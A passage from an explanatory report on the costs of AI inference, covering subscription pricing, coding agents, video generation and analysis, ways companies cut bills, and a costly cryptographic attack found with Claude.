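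Companies can also give free users a cheaper model. On October 9, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the smallest model in the app, and reserved Flash and Pro for paying customers.

### Flat-fee subscriptions

Bisaha (2026), in *A handful of American households pay for AI*, reports that only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use. Among these subscribers, a small change in the number of heavy users can determine whether a flat fee is profitable. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people pay $20 a month. If 95 of them use $4 of inference each and five use $300 each, the provider spends $1,880 of its $2,000 revenue. If two of the light users start running agents and also use $300 each, the provider loses $472 a month.

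A quick question to Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's software-development platform GitHub, could cost the customer the same as an agent session lasting several hours. In April 2026, GitHub said that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of inference and that its pricing was "no longer sustainable". It had already tightened limits on individual plans and paused some sales of its business plan.

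Since June 1, Copilot has charged for the tokens customers use, at each model's list price. The $10 plan includes $10 of usage and the $39 plan includes $39. Simple code completions still have no extra charge, presumably because they need little computing.

Some heavy users expected much larger bills. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that one user's estimated monthly cost rose from $44.68 to $754.29, while another subscriber to the $39 plan expected to pay $847. According to the French article *Combien coûte l'IA ?*, some customers said they had used up a month's credits in a day. These cases show how much a customer could use under a flat fee without paying more, but they may not be typical, since people with large bills are more likely to post about them.

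Business customers can make the problem worse by using consumer plans for work. In February, 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products went through personal plans, according to data from the expense-management company Ramp cited in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*.

Cursor, the coding tool that was losing money on its subscriptions in January, has since reached a positive gross margin, according to The Information.

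### Coding agents

An engineer's time is expensive enough to pay for many tokens. Rolfes' $17 for ten minutes comes to about $100 an hour. Suppose that an engineer would need two hours, or $200, to make a change to a program. An agent's attempt costs $2, a colleague spends 15 minutes ($25) reviewing it, and the team accepts half the attempts:

cost per accepted change = ($2 + $25) / 0.5 = $54

The agent saves $146, and would still save money at any acceptance rate above 13.5%. But if the engineer could have made the change in 20 minutes, for $33, using the agent would waste $21.

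Tokens are a small part of this cost. Doubling their price raises the cost per accepted change from $54 to $58, while halving the review time lowers it to $29. Even if the tokens for each attempt cost $20, an accepted change would cost $90. A company with these costs has more reason to pay for a model whose work is easy to review than to look for cheaper tokens.

The software around the model can have a large effect on the token bill. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) tested agents that look for security flaws in programs. The agents below all ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same ten tasks. The last column is the total bill divided by the number of successes.

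| Agent software | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

The cost per success varied more than elevenfold even though token prices were the same. EnIGMA and Cybench drop old parts of a session when it gets too long, which may force the model to repeat its analysis. Methods designed to save tokens didn't reliably lower the cost per success. One of them, PAgent, lowered it from $2.68 to $1.70 for the agent Codex but raised it from $4.21 to $7.74 for EnIGMA. The success rates are rough because there were only ten tasks.

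Rejected work can also multiply the cost. *EnactToM* (2026) used an agent to write test problems for other AI systems. Each draft cost $0.74 to generate, but automatic checks rejected most drafts, so each accepted problem cost $9.70.

None of these costs includes people's time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking will increasingly limit the use of agents, because computing makes automation cheaper while experts' time remains scarce. It suggests that chatbots and image generators succeeded early partly because people can judge their output quickly. It warns that companies will be tempted to skip checking as automation gets cheaper relative to checking. Skipping it makes an agent look cheaper until someone has to fix a mistake that was missed. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that a cheaper run can raise the total cost of a job if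 it leads to more rework.

Estimating what a task is worth is also difficult. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, has at least two people do each task without AI, averages the two shortest valid times, and estimates a market price for the task. A company can use these figures to compare an agent's bill with the cost of the work it replaces, but the work is worth that much only if someone would otherwise have paid for it.

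### Video generation

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing its video generator Sora, about six months after launching it as an app. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora cost about $1 million a day, while its users fell from about a million to 500,000. With 500,000 users, that is about $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month, three times the price of a standard ChatGPT subscription.

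Outlook Respawn puts OpenAI's cost at $1.30 per video clip, without explaining where the estimate comes from. At that cost, a $20 subscription would pay for 15 clips. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, some users could make about five clips a day for free, which would have cost OpenAI up to $6.50 per person per day.

An article from Fudan University cites revenue of about $2.1 million since Sora's launch, or roughly 1% of six months' costs at $1 million a day. That figure may leave out any share of ChatGPT subscriptions, which brought in most of Sora's income. The article also cites operating costs of more than $5 billion, or about $28 million a day, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports.

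Besides cost, The Decoder mentions copyright problems, concern about OpenAI's reputation and competition from Anthropic as reasons for the closure. OpenAI moved the computing capacity to coding, business and agent products, which it expected to be more valuable. When accelerators are scarce, a product has to earn more than other uses of the same machines, so covering its costs may not be enough.

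Video generation can still be profitable for other customers. Suppose an advertising agency keeps one clip in 20, and an employee on $100 an hour spends a minute judging each clip. A usable clip then costs 20 × ($1.30 + $1.67), or about $59, which could be much less than the cost of filming the scene. xAI and Google kept developing video models after Sora's closure, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI now wants to bring it back.

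### Continuous video analysis

A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 946 million frames a year. If a company spends a thousandth of a cent more on each frame than it earns, it loses about $9,500 per camera per year, or $9.5 million on a thousand cameras.

Sending every frame to even a very cheap language model would therefore be expensive. Suppose each frame takes up 300 input tokens and the model writes 10 tokens in reply. At Haiku 5.5's prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, one frame costs $0.000035. The table compares this cost with that of the small local computer described earlier, which is about 31 cents a day including electricity.

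| Method | Frames sent to the language model per year | Cost per camera per year |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, every frame | 946 million | $33,100 |
| Language model, one frame per second | 31.5 million | $1,100 |
| Language model, one frame per minute | 526,000 | $18 |
| Local detector, every frame | – | $112 |
| Local detector, with 100 frames a day sent on | 36,500 | $113 |

The last method is usually the most practical when events are rare but important. The local detector runs on every frame, and the language model describes only the frames in which something happens. Sending the model one frame per minute is cheaper, but could miss a person who walks past in ten seconds.

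Human checking can cost more than the computing here too. If the detector raises one false alarm per million frames, a guard has to check 946 a year. At 50 cents each, the checks cost $473, more than four times the cost of the local computer. A more accurate detector could therefore save money even if it doubled the computing cost.

### How companies reduce the bill

Usage-based prices move the risk of heavy use to the customer, who then needs a way to control spending. When Copilot's new prices took effect, GitHub (2026) added spending limits for individual users. A company can share its included usage among employees and choose whether to stop or pay extra when that usage runs out. Such limits matter because spending can grow faster than managers expect. Wallstreetcn reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months. Uber hadn't planned for that much spending, though the work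 may still have been worth the money.

Companies also use smaller models for routine work. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, predicts that 80% of AI work will move to models that cost 99% less within 12 to 18 months. If that work now accounts for 80% of spending, the total bill would fall by 79%. Failures that take up people's time can easily cancel the saving. In Rolfes' example, Opus succeeds 90% of the time, and a model 99% cheaper would save money only if its success rate stayed above 87%.

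Caching can affect the cost of inference as much as the choice of model does. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents wrote training tasks for other models, a cache failure raised the bill for GLM-5.3 to $746.55. The paper estimates that the bill would have been $168.20, less than a quarter as much, if the cache had worked as well as it did for the other agents. A company that looked only at list prices would have missed this difference.

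The discounts for overnight work described earlier save a smaller share of the full cost when failures take up people's time. At half price, the token cost of an Opus task would fall from 67 to 33 cents, but with $17 of human time per failure, the full cost would fall only from $2.56 to $2.22.

### When the price of a token matters little

Rolfes argues that the price per token is a poor guide to which model a business should use, because the value of the work and the cost of mistakes vary much more. The output prices Rolfes compares range from $4.25 to $50 per million tokens, a 12-fold difference. A failure costs almost nothing in a rough draft, but can cost hundreds of dollars if a wrong answer reaches a customer or regulator. The value of success varies even more in the examples above, from 2.5 cents for an ad view to $200 of an engineer's time saved by a code change, an 8,000-fold difference.

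This argument is convincing for expensive work, but it doesn't apply to a free chatbot or a camera service. Their operators can't charge more for an ad view or a frame just because the model is better, so a tenfold change in the price of tokens can determine whether the product is viable.

Finding an attack on a cryptographic scheme is an extreme example of work that can justify a large inference bill. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage, enough to pay an engineer for 1,000 hours at $100 an hour.

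Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), so checking the attack seems to have been quick. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so no working systems had to replace it.

The $100,000 is the cost of one successful search, but the cost per discovery also depends on how often searches succeed. If only one such search in ten found a serious flaw, each discovery would cost $1 million. That could still be a good price for a scheme that billions of devices might use, but a poor one for a scheme unlikely to become a standard.
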